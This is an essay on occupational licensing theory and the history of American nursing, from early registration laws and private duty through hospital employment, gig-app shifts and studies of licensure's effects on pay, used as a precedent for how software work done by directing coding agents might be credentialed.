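# How occupations become licensed, credentialed and mass-employed: nursing as a precedent for software work done by directing AI

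## What makes an occupation a profession, and how governments regulate entry

A growing share of software comes from people who tell an AI system what to build and then check the result. If this becomes the usual way of making software, the work might become a profession with exams and a licence, or a large salaried occupation with neither. Nursing is a good precedent because it has gone through most of the possible changes. In about a century, American nursing grew from a few thousand hospital-trained women working for private patients into one of the largest licensed occupations in the country. Along the way, nurses fought over who should get in, who should set the standard, what the work should pay, and whether new ways of organising it were lowering the skill it required. People who direct AI now face the same questions.

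The AI that software workers direct is a coding agent, a program that carries out a software task over many steps from an instruction in ordinary language. Suppose the owner of an online shop wants customers to be able to reset their passwords. The agent searches the shop's existing code, writes the new parts, runs tests, fixes what fails and returns a set of changes. The person directing it writes the instruction, notices that the reset link should expire after an hour, tries out the result, sends it back if it is wrong, and takes the blame if a thief uses it to get into someone's account. This work is usually called oversight. Nobody has settled how much a person needs to know about software to do it well, or whether she must be able to write the code herself.

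### Occupation, profession, credential

An occupation is any recognised line of work. A profession is narrower, though scholars disagree about how much narrower. In *Specialization and Regulation*, the economists Law and Kim (2004) collect several definitions. The most demanding is the sociologist Paul Starr's, in which a profession regulates itself through required training and discipline by colleagues, rests on specialised technical knowledge, and has a code of ethics that puts service ahead of profit. Law and Kim note that most definitions describe professionals as selling specialised services whose quality buyers can hardly check before paying. American judges reasoned similarly in malpractice cases, treating a doctor's negligence as a wrong done to the patient rather than a breach of contract because patients knew too little to bargain as equals.

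By these definitions, it is doubtful whether programming is a profession. Programmers have specialised knowledge, and few customers can judge code by looking at it, but no body of colleagues can stop a bad programmer from working.

Professionalisation is the process by which an occupation gains control over its training, entry and standards, and it can stall at any point. A credential is any formal proof of competence, such as a degree, certificate, registration or licence. Before the late nineteenth century, Americans counted only medicine, law and theology as "learned professions". Professional and technical workers grew from a little over 4 percent of the labour force in 1900 to about 20 percent in 2000.

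### Three degrees of regulation

The least restrictive credential is a private certificate, which an association, school or company gives to people who meet its standard. Kleiner (2017), in *The influence of occupational licensing and regulation*, notes that a nonprofit industry body usually runs the process and that people without the certificate may do the same work. Cisco, which makes network equipment, certifies network engineers this way, and employers can choose whether to require the certificate.

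Under a registration law, the state reserves a title for people who meet its standard but leaves the work open to everyone. The Cato Institute gives interior design as an example. Anyone may plan a client's living room for money, but only someone who meets the state's qualifications may use the title "certified interior designer".

Licensing also makes it illegal to do the work without a licence. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) ranks it as the most restrictive form of regulation because it protects both the title and the scope of practice, meaning the tasks that the law allows the occupation to perform. Licensing covers physicians but also occupations that need far less training, and a licence need not be hard to get. Until 2018 Missouri required hair braiders to hold a cosmetology licence. The state then created a separate licence for braiders,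 which costs $20 and requires a training video of four to six hours and inspections by the licensing board (Klein, 2022).

Modern licensing is fairly new in the United States. In *Occupational Liberty and Licensing before the US Civil War*, Wright surveyed 15,000 statutes and found that before the war governments licensed only doctors, lawyers and ship pilots in the modern sense. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) estimates that licensing laws covered about 5 percent of the workforce in 1950 and cover at least 20 percent today. Klein puts the current figure closer to 30 percent.

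An occupation can deliberately move from one degree of regulation to the next. *Regulation through titling laws*, a case study of interior designers, describes industry leaders who sought a reserved title as the first step towards a full licence. They cited dangers to the public, but the study found no evidence of these. Nurses also won a reserved title first and a licence later.

What nurses called registration, economists call certification. *What Are the Long Run Effects of Nurse Occupational Licensure?* (Law and Marks, 2014) describes the early nursing laws as "voluntary certification", since nurses without the state's approval could still practise. But a State of Oklahoma checklist that ranks forms of regulation by strictness treats "registration" as weaker than "government certification". The forms are easier to distinguish by what an unqualified person may legally do. Where only private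 certificates exist, she may do the work and use the title. Under a registration law in the nurses' sense, she may do the work but not use the title, and under a licensing law she may not do the work.

### Two theories of why licences exist

The Council of State Governments opened a 1952 study of licensing with a story in which representatives of a trade asked a Midwestern governor for a licensing law to protect the public from frauds and incompetents. The governor asked whether they wanted to protect the public or to shut out competitors and raise prices. Their spokesman replied, "Governor, we're interested in a little of each."

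Economists have built a theory on each motive. Stigler set out the capture theory in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), arguing that industries generally acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. A group with political influence could ask the state for cash, but it would have to share the cash with everyone who then joined. Controlling entry limits how many people share the gains. Voters rarely resist a licensing law because each customer loses only a little from it, less than fighting it would cost, while each practitioner gains a good deal.

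This reasoning also suggests which occupations will fail to get a licence. Organised customers oppose licensing, and so do employers, who would pay the higher wages. Stigler found that veterinarians got licensing laws later in states with more livestock per rural resident, where farmers had more reason to object. He also observed that people in licensed occupations worked for businesses less often than those in unlicensed ones, and that occupations hired in a national market, such as engineers and scientists, had no licence or only a partial one. Software workers closely fit this description. Stigler's statistical evidence was thin, though, as more than half of the coefficients in his state-by-state comparison were not significant.

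The public-interest theory starts from the buyer's ignorance. If patients cannot tell a good doctor from a quack, they will pay both the same, and good doctors will find something better to do. The economist Hayne Leland worked this out formally in 1979. The blog Healthcare Economist gives a simplified version, in which sellers range evenly in quality from 0 to 1. A seller of quality q could earn R(q) elsewhere, and R rises with quality. Every seller gets the same price p, which depends on average quality and on the number of sellers. Those who could earn more elsewhere leave. If the best seller who stays has quality m, then the number of sellers is m, their average quality is m/2, and the market settles where

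R(m) = p(m/2, m).

A seller slightly better than m would raise the average, and buyers would value the whole service more. But she would collect only the common price, so she stays away. Now let the state bar everyone below quality L. The number of sellers becomes m − L, average quality becomes (m + L)/2, and the market settles where

R(m) = p((m + L)/2, m − L).

When a minimum standard removes the worst sellers, buyers will pay more, and the higher price attracts people who previously had better options. Leland concluded that such a standard can leave society better off, but that a profession setting its own standard will probably set it too high. Metzger questioned the first conclusion in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreeing that hidden quality damages markets but showing that licensing is no longer always desirable if suppliers have decreasing opportunity costs.

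Both theories predict higher pay, so a rise in wages after licensing doesn't show which is right. Law and Marks look instead at the number of workers, which should fall over time if licensing is a barrier and rise if it signals quality and so raises demand. In Leland's model, though, the better sellers who arrive outnumber the worse ones who leave only if a small gain in average quality adds more to the price than the same gain in a seller's own quality adds to what she could earn elsewhere. So growth after licensing counts against capture, while a decline fits either theory. The theories also differ on the quality of the service, which should improve under the public-interest theory and stay the same or get worse under capture. Comparing quality is a better test but much harder to do, because few services leave a measurable record of how good they were.

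### Law and Kim's test on eleven occupations

Law and Kim applied both tests to the years 1880 to 1930, when American states passed most of their first licensing laws. They studied architects, attorneys, barbers, beauticians, dentists, engineers, nurses, physicians, plumbers, teachers and veterinarians. They took the date of each state's first law mainly from the Council of State Governments and the number of workers from the census.

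They first asked what led a state to regulate an occupation early. They used the share of people living in cities to indicate how hard it was for customers to judge quality, reasoning that city dwellers are less likely than villagers to know a local doctor's reputation. They used the occupation's size relative to the population to indicate its influence. More urban states regulated architects, attorneys, physicians and veterinarians sooner. Size mattered for eight of the eleven occupations, including nurses.

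Law and Kim then asked whether the laws kept people out. A simple comparison would mislead, because a state with many barbers is also more likely to license barbers. They therefore predicted whether a state licensed an occupation from how many of the other ten occupations it had licensed. This method works only if a state's general tendency to license has no other connection with how fast the occupation grows, which is open to doubt. On this estimate, licensing slowed the growth of four occupations: architects, dentists, physicians and veterinarians. The number of beauticians grew faster after licensing. For the other six occupations, including nurses, they found no effect they could distinguish from zero.

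Enough records survive from medicine to test whether stricter rules improved the quality of care. Law and Kim scored each state on seven requirements, such as a licensing exam and a four-year medical degree. Rules that lengthened doctors' education reduced the number of doctors most. States that tightened their rules had fewer deaths among infants, among women in childbirth and from appendicitis, all of which a competent doctor could help prevent at the time. Deaths from cancer, which doctors could then do little about, did not change, so it is less likely that stricter states were simply healthier places. Diabetes is a small puzzle, since stricter rules did not reduce deaths from it even after insulin arrived in 1922.

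Doctors' incomes were no higher in the stricter states, though under both theories they should have been. Malpractice suits became more common, which Law and Kim attribute to licences giving courts a clearer standard to hold doctors to.

They judged the evidence as a whole more consistent with the public-interest theory, but conceded that they could not rule out capture. Their use of cities as evidence is weak, because Stigler had also used an occupation's concentration in large cities, but to measure how easily its members could organise and lobby. An early law in an urban state is therefore consistent with either theory. The income result is also limited, because it covers only physicians from 1929 to 1932, when the Depression was disrupting everyone's earnings and the states' rules had largely converged.

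The finding of no effect for nurses means less than it appears to. Law and Kim counted a state as licensing nurses from its first nursing law, and 43 of the 48 states had one by 1920. But Law and Marks call these laws voluntary certification. They let everyone go on nursing, so there is little reason to expect them to have reduced the number of nurses. Even a mandatory licence takes time to have an effect, because legislators almost always exempt people already at work from the new requirement (known as grandfathering).

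Later research with more data found that both motives played a part. Carollo and colleagues traced more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020. Occupations whose tasks could plausibly harm customers were licensed earlier and in more states, as the public-interest theory predicts. But the chance of a licensing law also rose by 20 percentage points within five years of the founding of a state professional association. In a June 2026 revision, they add that states became more likely to license an occupation when immigration brought its members new competitors. To study the effects of present-day licences, the economists Kleiner and Soltas compared occupations that some states license more heavily than others. They found that licensing raised wages and reduced employment. Customers valued the licensed service more, enough to offset 80 percent of the higher prices, but workers and customers were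 both worse off overall.

One of Law and Kim's explanations is directly relevant to software. They suggest that the public cares little about regulating engineers and nurses because firms hire them and can judge their work. Stigler also expected weak licensing where firms do the hiring, but because employers lobby against it. Nursing did not follow this pattern. When most trained nurses worked for private patients, who were poorly placed to judge them, the law protected only a title. Compulsory licensing came later and spread in the decades when nurses worked mainly for hospitals.

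## How nursing became a mass workforce of hospital employees

American hospitals began training nurses in the 1870s but employed few graduates until the 1930s. They taught young women on their wards and replaced them with new students once they qualified, leaving the graduates to look for private patients. Nurses' later move into salaried jobs depended less on credentials than on who could afford to pay a nurse and whether a hospital could get the same work done more cheaply.

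### Training schools and student labour

The number of American hospitals grew from 178 in 1873 to 4,400 in 1909, according to the University of Maryland School of Nursing's *From the Wards to ICU*. Surgeons had learned to prevent infection, and the new treatments needed someone at the bedside who could read, do arithmetic, spot a complication and act on it. Until then most sick Americans had relied on female relatives for care. The historian Whelan, in *When the Business of Nursing was the Nursing Business*, traces the training schools to this need for skilled bedside care.

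A school also gave the hospital a staff. Students did most of the nursing and received lodging, meals and a small allowance. They learned the hospital's procedures by carrying them out, mostly without teachers. Within three years they graduated and left, and the hospital admitted others. It rarely hired its own graduates, because students cost less and took orders more readily. About 600 hospitals ran schools in 1900, according to Penn Nursing's *Workforce Issues*, and more than 800 did by 1904.

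By the mid-1930s there were 1,583 nursing schools, and a committee of nurses and educators had spent eight years examining them. According to Time magazine, the committee found that students scrubbed floors, carried slops, made beds and ran errands. It thought a hospital needed at least 100 patients a day to teach nursing properly, but half of the hospitals with schools had fewer than 75 beds. It considered only a few dozen schools unquestionably good.

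This system produced too many nurses. Each hospital admitted as many students as its wards needed, regardless of how many families could afford a nurse. Three years later, those students graduated and looked for private patients. Software companies that give routine coding to agents may also have found a cheap substitute for trained staff, but unlike student nurses, agents don't graduate and compete for the remaining jobs.

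### Private duty and the nurses' registries

In 1923 the Committee for the Study of Nursing Education published a survey usually called the Goldmark report, after its main author, Josephine Goldmark. It estimated that about 80 percent of practising nurses worked in private duty. A private duty nurse looked after one patient around the clock, seven days a week, for as long as the illness lasted. The patient or the family hired and paid her. When patients began going into hospital, their nurses went with them, still at the patients' expense. Hospital patients who couldn't afford their own nurse had to rely on student nurses.

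At first nurses found cases by word of mouth and by writing to doctors, which worked badly in a large city. Many hospitals then opened registries, agencies that took calls from patients and sent out nurses. A hospital registry normally placed only graduates of its own school, so a nurse who moved to another city struggled to find work. Nurses began to favour a central registry for each city, and their leaders wanted nurses to own it. Isabel Hampton Robb and Lavinia Dock, two of the most prominent, opposed control by medical societies, which had little interest in raising the standard of nursing. Local nurses' associations opened many of the central registries. The American Nurses Association found 40 in 1915 and 75 in 1924, and by 1950 there were about 164.

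Whelan describes how nurses paid for the registries. In New York, a county association raised the money for its 1910 registry by selling bonds to members and collecting from nursing schools' alumnae associations. Chicago's nurses and alumnae associations gave close to $4,000 in 1913. Once open, registries depended on yearly fees from the nurses on their lists, and most registries had no other income.

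To join a professional registry, a nurse might need to have graduated from a nursing school, registered with the state and joined the American Nurses Association. The registry checked the credentials she sent in so that families and doctors did not have to. This check mattered because the registration laws that states passed from 1903 reserved only a title, so unregistered women could still work as nurses. A registry could not stop them, but it could refuse to refer patients to them.

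The head registrar had to bring in business and share out cases fairly, and was often on call day and night. New York's first registrar, a former superintendent of nurses at Massachusetts General Hospital, turned out to be poor at business and left after four years. Her successor, Irene Yokum, knew the local market, and business grew until the board began an ambitious expansion in 1928. Yokum resigned the next year, the Depression reduced membership and income, and the registry closed in 1932.

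Chicago's registry had a larger membership and kept the same director, Lucy Van Frank, for almost 30 years. When calls for nurses became scarce in the Depression, it lent money to nurses in trouble, helped them sell handmade goods and relaxed its on-call rules so that they could live more cheaply in their home towns. It also encouraged hospitals to hire its nurses by the day. It stayed open for 67 years, until 1980.

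These registries gave some nurses control over their work, but until the middle of the century they routinely barred Black nurses, who set up their own registry in New York. *Through the Eyes of Black Nurses* traces this exclusion to the training system, which white nurse leaders had designed for white, middle-class, Protestant women born in the United States.

### From fees to wages

Private duty nursing paid poorly even before the Depression. Patients found the fees a heavy expense, yet most nurses could not earn an adequate yearly income because cases were scarce. Time's *Nurses & Purses* reported that the average private nurse worked less than eight months a year and earned about $1,800. It also reported that 20,000 new nurses had graduated in a single June, four times the number of new doctors.

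The Depression made matters much worse, since few families could still pay for a nurse. By the mid-1930s, the schools were graduating 25,000 nurses a year, and the National League of Nursing Education was campaigning for hospitals to replace their students with graduates. The League proposed paying the graduates $50 a month plus room and board, and hiring servants at $40 a month for the menial work.

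The League also wanted to close many hospital schools and move training into universities. It expected this to produce better nurses and cut the number of new nurses from 25,000 a year to perhaps a few thousand. Its concern for quality is hard to separate from a wish for fewer competitors, as with the tradesmen who told their governor they wanted "a little of each".

Hospitals agreed in principle, but few acted at first. Treatment, however, was becoming too complicated to leave to students. Middle-class patients who could no longer afford private nurses expected the hospital to provide personal care, and the private and semi-private rooms replacing large wards needed more nurses. Unemployed graduates were also available at low wages, so hospitals probably saved less by using students than they had before. By 1941, according to Penn Nursing, 47 percent of active registered nurses worked for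 institutions and 27 percent in private duty.

The war then took many nurses out of hospitals and into the armed forces. Congress responded in 1943 with the Bolton Act, which created the Cadet Nurse Corps. Petry, who directed nurse education at the US Public Health Service, wrote that Congress had provided enough money to help every nurse prepare for the work. The government paid students' tuition and an allowance, and in return the students promised to stay in essential nursing until the war ended. About 124,000 of them graduated.

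Under the Hill-Burton Act of 1946, Congress gave the states money to build hospitals, which then needed staff. Health insurance helped fill the beds. By 1950 half of all active nurses worked in hospitals, and the share in private duty had fallen to about 20 percent. In 2008, 62 percent worked in hospitals.

When hospitals finally hired graduate nurses, they had trouble keeping them. Working conditions after the war were so bad that many nurses left or never applied. Hospitals were reluctant to improve the jobs and hired less-trained practical nurses and aides instead. In the 1960s, hospitals successfully lobbied for federal money to train more nurses.

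### The number of nurses since 1900

The Census Bureau's series for professional nurses excludes practical nurses and aides. The last column below shows each figure as a share of the Bureau's total for the labour force.

| Year | Professional nurses | Per 10,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 12,000 | 4 |
| 1910 | 82,000 | 22 |
| 1920 | 149,000 | 35 |
| 1930 | 294,000 | 60 |
| 1940 | 377,000 | 73 |
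| 1950 | 406,000 | 69 |
| 1960 | 592,000 | 87 |
| 1970 | 842,000 | about 105 |

The United States has about 3.3 million employed registered nurses, according to the latest Bureau of Labor Statistics figure, cited in *Uber for Nursing* (Wells and Ustek Spilda, 2024). That is roughly one American worker in fifty. More than 5 million people hold a registered nurse's licence, so many qualified nurses are retired, doing something else or not working.

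Some of the changes in the table come from how nurses were counted. The sevenfold rise between 1900 and 1910 is probably too large, since the Census Bureau warns in *Comparative Occupation Statistics 1870-1930* that occupation figures from before 1910 are often only roughly comparable with later ones. The dip in nurses' share of the workforce in 1950 comes mainly from a new classification that counted students separately. Under the older classification, there were 491,000 nurses that year, or 83 in every 10,000 workers.

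Combining these totals with the surveys of where nurses worked gives about 120,000 private duty nurses in 1920, 100,000 around 1941 and 80,000 around 1950. These are rough estimates from different sources, and the number of private duty nurses must have been higher at some point in the 1920s, when the occupation doubled. Even so, private duty shrank slowly while hospital employment grew fast. Most of the occupation's growth after 1920 came from nurses who took salaried jobs.

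### Were nurses pushed into hospital jobs?

David Wagner argued in 1980 that nursing went through proletarianisation between 1932 and 1946, meaning that people who had worked for themselves came to depend on a wage and lost control over their work. In his account, unemployment drove nurses into hospital jobs they did not want, where managers decided their hours and tasks. He and other historians of the period found that nurses resisted the move. In private duty work, a nurse could choose her cases and had no supervisor at the bedside. In 1946 the American Nurses Association endorsed collective bargaining, which makes more sense for employees than for independent practitioners.

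A rival account stresses security. The University of Maryland School of Nursing's *Fee for Service* describes private duty nurses as independent but isolated and economically insecure. They often played down their technical skill for clients who cared more about "breeding". A steady wage would have appealed to a nurse who had no work for four months of the year. The League's campaign for hospital jobs also suggests that some nurses wanted them. But its president was also dean of Yale's nursing school, and educators like her may not have spoken for private duty nurses waiting for work.

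Others argue that hospitals needed a permanent skilled staff, whatever nurses preferred, because patients were sicker, procedures more complicated and insurance more common. This explains why hospitals wanted more nurses, but not why they wanted them as employees, since they could have kept calling the registries.

Whelan found that demand for private duty nurses rose again in the late 1930s, when hospitals began using them as temporary staff, and stayed high well after the war. The registries could not supply enough of them, so hospitals turned to hiring their own nurses. This doesn't fit Wagner's explanation well, because if unemployment had been the main reason nurses took hospital jobs, they should have gone back to private duty once demand recovered. Wagner is more convincing about what nurses lost, since many left nursing after the war rather than accept the conditions in hospitals.

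Most software workers are already employees, so directing coding agents will not make them wage-earners for the first time. Wagner's argument would apply to them only if they lost control over how they do their work.

### Hiring by the shift returns

Since about 2016 some nurses have again been finding work one job at a time, through phone apps such as ShiftKey, Clipboard Health and CareRev. Wells and Ustek Spilda explain how the apps work. A nurse agrees to a background check and uploads her licence, vaccination records and the results of tuberculosis and drug tests, but nobody interviews her. She then applies for an open shift at a nearby hospital or nursing home. On some apps nurses bid, and the shift goes to the one who will accept the lowest rate. Software approves her, records when she starts and finishes, and pays her. Afterwards the hospital or nursing home rates her, and the app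 company adds scores of its own, which affect the shifts she can get next.

Dana, a nurse in St Louis who gets shifts through the CareRev app, arranges childcare and wakes at five in the morning to find out whether she still has a shift. She gets nothing if the hospital cancels more than two hours before the start, and sometimes gets two to four hours' pay if it cancels later. If she cancels at the last minute, her rating falls. Wells (2026) also told a House subcommittee, in her testimony *On Call for America*, that an app can offer two nurses different pay for the same shift at the same hospital.

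These nurses all hold state licences, which keep unqualified people from taking their shifts but give the nurses no say over what a shift pays or whether the hospital cancels it. The old registries gave nurses more influence, since nurses owned them, paid for them and used them to negotiate fees and conditions. Investors own the apps, and the ten most prominent apps have raised nearly $1.4 billion. The companies take a cut of what hospitals pay and often set the rate.

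The travel nursing agencies that appeared in the 1970s fall somewhere between permanent hospital jobs and shifts booked through an app. They place a nurse at one hospital for several weeks, usually as an employee with benefits, and she has someone to call when things go wrong. By contrast, a nursing assistant in Georgia who took shifts through ShiftKey says in the AI Now Institute's *Uber for Nursing Part II* (2026), "You really have no one to talk to".

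Wells told Rodrigo and Hendrix (2026), in *AI, Gig Work, and the Future of Nursing*, that there are no good figures for how many nurses use the gig apps, or even for whether most shifts go to registered nurses or nursing assistants. Much of the evidence on conditions comes from interviews with 15 nurses and 14 nursing assistants, who may not be typical, and the AI Now Institute campaigns for tighter regulation. The companies did not respond to Proof News' request for comment for *Nurses Bid for Shifts on AI-Powered Gig Apps*.

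The effect on pay is also uncertain. Wells calls bidding a "race to the bottom", but she and Ustek Spilda cite a study of nursing homes that found app nurses often earned more per hour than permanent staff. Both could be true. One hospital manager said the software offers the most money where the need is greatest, and another said it saves her from raising pay for everyone who picks up a shift.

Many nurses choose the apps for reasons a private duty nurse would have recognised. Some need extra income, and others have children or sick parents and can't work a hospital's schedule. Wells and Ustek Spilda argue that the shortage hospitals complain of is really a shortage of jobs nurses will accept, and the 5 million licences give this some support. The apps seem to be less common where nurses have a union.

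The companies are now trying to settle their legal status. Wells, Pinto and Ustek Spilda found that since 2022 legislators in at least 17 states have introduced bills treating the apps as something other than staffing agencies, though most are pending or withdrawn. An Ohio bill would classify the nurses as independent contractors, without a right to the minimum wage. A Wisconsin senator who sponsored a similar bill compared the apps to an online bulletin board, although the apps vet applicants, score their work and pay them. In 2025 New York instead required the apps to follow the same rules as other healthcare staffing agencies.

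## How nurse registration became a licence to practise

After 1903, patients in a few states could recognise a trained nurse by her title, but anyone could still nurse for pay. Nurses' associations took about seventy more years to persuade almost every state to require a licence. Economists disagree about whether the requirement raised nurses' pay, but they have found little evidence that it made registered nurses scarce.

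### The laws of 1903

North Carolina's governor signed the first American nurse registration law on 3 March 1903. New Jersey and New York followed in April and Virginia in May. Dorsey (2008), a former director of Virginia's nursing board, notes that the women who campaigned for these laws could not yet vote.

All four laws reserved the title "registered nurse", set an examination for graduates of training schools and made an exception for people already nursing. They differed on who would judge the candidates. Virginia's board had five nurses, North Carolina's had three nurses and two doctors, and New Jersey had no board until it amended its law. In New York the Regents, who oversaw the state's education system, appointed the examiners and approved the schools.

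Under the New York act, part of which Rochester Regional Health reproduces, a registered nurse had to be over 21, of good moral character, and a graduate of an approved hospital school with a course of at least two years. Nobody else could use the title or the letters "R.N.". But North Carolina's law expressly protected the right of any person to work as a nurse, "whether trained or untrained". Maryland's 1904 law, in the version kept by the Maryland State Archives, exempted anyone who nursed for hire without claiming to be a graduate, certified or registered nurse.

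Most states protected fewer titles than Maryland. *State Registration in America* (1916) counted 39 states with nursing laws in 1914 and classed 31 of them as permissive. In those states a woman could call herself a trained, qualified or certified nurse without registering, and correspondence schools went on selling quick courses. The article called the other eight laws compulsory, but they only barred people from practising "as a registered nurse" without an examination. According to Dorsey, very few early laws required every nurse to register, and those that did often cancelled the requirement with exceptions.

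Even these mild laws met resistance. Florence Nightingale had opposed registration in Britain because she thought neither years of training nor written answers could show whether a nurse could care for the sick. Doctors led the opposition in Massachusetts, where nurses campaigned from 1904 to 1910. In Ohio, a 1904 bill failed partly because nurses wanted nurses on their board and women could not hold state office. In Kentucky, a legislator who opposed the bill collapsed in the Capitol. Two nurses revived him, and he promised them his vote before he died that evening. The bill then passed the House with three votes against.

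### Why many nurses did not register

Registering was not expensive. *Historical Highlights*, a chronology published by the state of Massachusetts, gives the fee in 1910 as $5. A nurse there with five years' experience could skip the examination if she applied within a year. Many eligible nurses still did not register.

The main reason was that private duty patients did not have to check credentials. A family that relied on its doctor or on a hospital's registry had little use for a state certificate. Registration mattered more to nurses who joined a professional registry that required it.

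The certificate was also hard to use in another state, although nurses moved often. The educator Adelaide Nutting called them "the wandering spirits of the Earth" in a 1904 paper on whether states should accept one another's nurses. Hall (1918), in *Nurse Registration in America*, wrote that 46 states had passed registration laws and that no two were exactly alike.

British nurses were campaigning for a register at the same time. *The Profession of British Nurses* (1917) argued that a register was worth exactly as much as the monopoly of employment it conferred, and that its economic value to registered nurses was "nil" if employers went on hiring unregistered ones. The article contrasted nurses with midwives, since the Midwives Act already barred uncertified women from regularly attending births for money except under a doctor's direction.

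Enforcement was another weakness. Lavinia Dock had warned American nurses in 1900 that a state would not bother to enforce a law made for their benefit. She thought nurses should bring the prosecutions themselves, because any other group that did would end up controlling them.

The laws therefore did little to shrink the untrained workforce. The census counted roughly 150,000 untrained nurses in 1920, about as many as trained nurses, and the untrained total was roughly the same in 1930.

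### New York's law of 1938

By the 1930s New York's nurses had too little work and too many competitors. A study for the state's education department estimated that 32,404 registered nurses and 36,579 unlicensed ones were working there in 1930. The total had grown by 82 percent in eight years, while the population grew by 22 percent. The state nurses' association wanted to stop unlicensed women from charging the same fees as its members. It won over the hospitals by promising to ease an earlier rule that made it hard for nurses trained in other states to get a New York licence.

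The 1938 law required everyone who nursed for pay to hold a licence. It was also the first American law to define nursing, which a state must do before it can forbid unlicensed people to practise it. It created one licence for registered nurses and another for practical nurses, who had less training, and made violations a misdemeanour.

The state then put off enforcement for a decade. The board received more applications than it could handle, so the legislature moved the deadline to 1941. Hospitals asked for more time because they were short of staff, and the war brought further delays. The requirement took effect in 1949. By then hospitals depended on aides, whom they could train quickly and pay little, and hospitals were campaigning against the compulsory licence they had once supported.

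They had little reason to worry, because the law did not define an aide's work. Interpretations of the law let the employer, or the doctor in a home case, decide what aides could do. By 1949, about 200,000 people nationwide worked as some kind of nurse's aide. A licence to direct coding agents would have the same gap if each company could decide which tasks counted as directing them.

### Which state came first

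New York passed the first law requiring everyone who nursed for pay to have a licence, but California was probably the first state to have such a law in force. Dorsey calls New York's law the first, while Law and Marks, in their 2014 draft, name California, in 1939. Law and Marks took their dates from the economist Alan Monheit's *An Economic Analysis of State Licensing of Nursing Labor* (1975), which lists New York under 1949, the year its requirement took effect.

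Sources disagree about when Massachusetts made nursing licences mandatory. The state's chronology gives 1958, but Law and Marks list the state as still without a mandatory licence in 1980. Monheit explains that he classed the law as permissive after the state's nursing board told him that the law did not cover staff in nursing and convalescent homes. Both classifications are defensible, because a hospital nurse in Boston needed a licence from 1958 but someone doing similar work in a nursing home did not.

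By Monheit's dates, five states had compulsory licences for registered nurses by 1949, 28 by the end of 1959, 45 by the end of 1969 and 48 by 1971, leaving only Georgia, Massachusetts and the District of Columbia without them. Another count for 1962 lists only eight compulsory laws, plus sixteen that state boards merely described as compulsory, whereas Monheit lists 30 by that year. This disagreement affects any study that depends on these dates.

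North Carolina was the first state to register nurses but among the slower ones to require a licence. Appalachian State University's *Timeline of Legislative Accomplishments* shows that the state added practical nurses to its law in 1947, defined nursing in 1953 and made the licence mandatory in 1965, 62 years after its first registration law.

### A second licence for practical nurses

Registered nurses were unsure whether to recognise their less-trained competitors or try to exclude them. At the American Nurses Association's convention in 1912, Grace Allison argued against giving legal recognition to "the partially trained attendant" while anyone could still call herself a nurse. But shortages led some states to provide for licensed attendants. Florida did so in 1913 and Virginia in 1918, when the First World War had taken many of its nurses. In 1937 the association's board refused to approve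 any formal courses for such workers until there was a way to control their practice.

Licensing offered that control, and in 1944 the state nursing boards asked the association to campaign for licences for practical nurses. By 1953 all but a few states had a licensing law. In 1946 the practical nurses' educational association defined them as working under the direction of a doctor or a registered nurse, with patients who were convalescent, chronically ill or not acutely sick. States usually grandfathered existing workers, and Virginia's licensed attendants became licensed practical nurses.

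The spread of practical nurses and aides also helps to explain why registered nurses wanted compulsory licences after they had moved into hospitals. A reserved title helps families who cannot tell which nurses have trained, but it does little to stop a hospital from knowingly hiring someone cheaper who has not. Only a rule about who may do the work can prevent that.

Monheit compared states in 1960 to test the effects of requiring nurses to hold a licence. Where registered nurses needed a licence, employers were willing to pay them about 9 percent more relative to practical nurses. Where practical nurses needed one, employers had about 27 percent more registered nurses for each practical nurse, apparently because the requirement discouraged people from becoming practical nurses. Because he compared states at a single date, other differences between them could be responsible. When he looked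 at changes during the 1960s, he found no strong effect.

He blamed the modest results partly on vague laws and poor enforcement. Lawsuits helped enforce the laws. In *Barber v. Reiking*, a needle broke while a practical nurse in Washington State was giving a small child an injection. A jury cleared the nurse and the doctor who employed her, but an appeal court overturned the verdict in 1966 because the judge had not told the jurors that breaking the licensing law was itself evidence of negligence. Under a registration law, the same injection would not have broken any rule. After this ruling, an employer who gave licensed work to someone without the right licence also had to consider that a court might treat it as evidence of negligence.

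Monheit's theory predicts that a licence will change hiring most where unlicensed workers previously did much of a task and that task makes up much of the job. Hospitals could move bed-making and feeding to aides and keep the rest for licensed staff. A licence to direct coding agents would be much more disruptive where people without a credential already do most of that work.

### One examination for every state

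The early boards set their own examinations, which was one reason a nurse registered in one state could not count on another state accepting her. In 1904 Nutting suggested that the states might one day need a central examining board.

The state boards eventually adopted a shared exam but kept their separate licences. Massachusetts used this exam, the State Board Test Pool Examination, from 1950, eight years before it made the licence mandatory. The boards were then meeting as a council of the American Nurses Association, which represented the nurses they regulated. In 1978 they left to form the independent National Council of State Boards of Nursing. Its National Council Licensure Examination (NCLEX) replaced the old exam in Massachusetts in 1983, with separate versions for registered and practical nurses. Since 1994 candidates have taken it on a computer that chooses each question based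 on their earlier answers.

A graduate in any state therefore takes the same test, but the state where she works still issues the licence and can take it away. The common standard also came before most of the laws that made a licence compulsory, so a state deciding in the 1950s or 1960s whether to require one did not have to invent a new measure of competence.

### What the licence did to pay and numbers

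States changed their laws in different years, so Law and Marks could compare nurses in states that already required a licence with nurses in those that did not. They wrote up three versions of the comparison, and the results changed between versions.

In *From Certification To Licensure*, Law and Marks (2013) used census records for 1950 to 1970 to compare states that switched to compulsory licences with states that did not. They found that the switch had little or no effect on pay or on the share of workers who were nurses.

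Their 2014 draft added the 1980 census and measured how long each state had required the licence, on the reasoning that grandfathering delays the effect. Iowa required a licence from 1963, so after a one-year lag an Iowa nurse in the 1970 census had six years of licensing. An Indiana nurse had none, since Indiana switched in 1971. For each nurse they estimated

pay = β × (years of licensing) + state effect + census-year effect + personal characteristics + error.

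The state effect removes lasting differences between states, such as a high cost of living. The census-year effect removes changes that happened everywhere. β is the remaining gain in annual pay from one more year of licensing.

The draft estimated that licensing raised registered nurses' pay by almost $100 more each year in 2014 dollars, or about $1,000 after ten years. The estimate was statistically significant only with added controls for characteristics such as education and hours, which licensing may itself have changed. The gain was small compared with the general rise in registered nurses' pay, which was $6,424 during the 1950s and $9,461 during the 1960s. For practical nurses, the estimate was positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The draft found no effect on the chance that a worker was a registered or practical nurse.

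*The Labor-Market Effects of Occupational Licensing Laws in Nursing* (Law and Marks, 2017) reported a larger effect, with licensing raising nurses' wages by 5 to 10 percent. It also found no evidence that licensing reduced the number of people in nursing.

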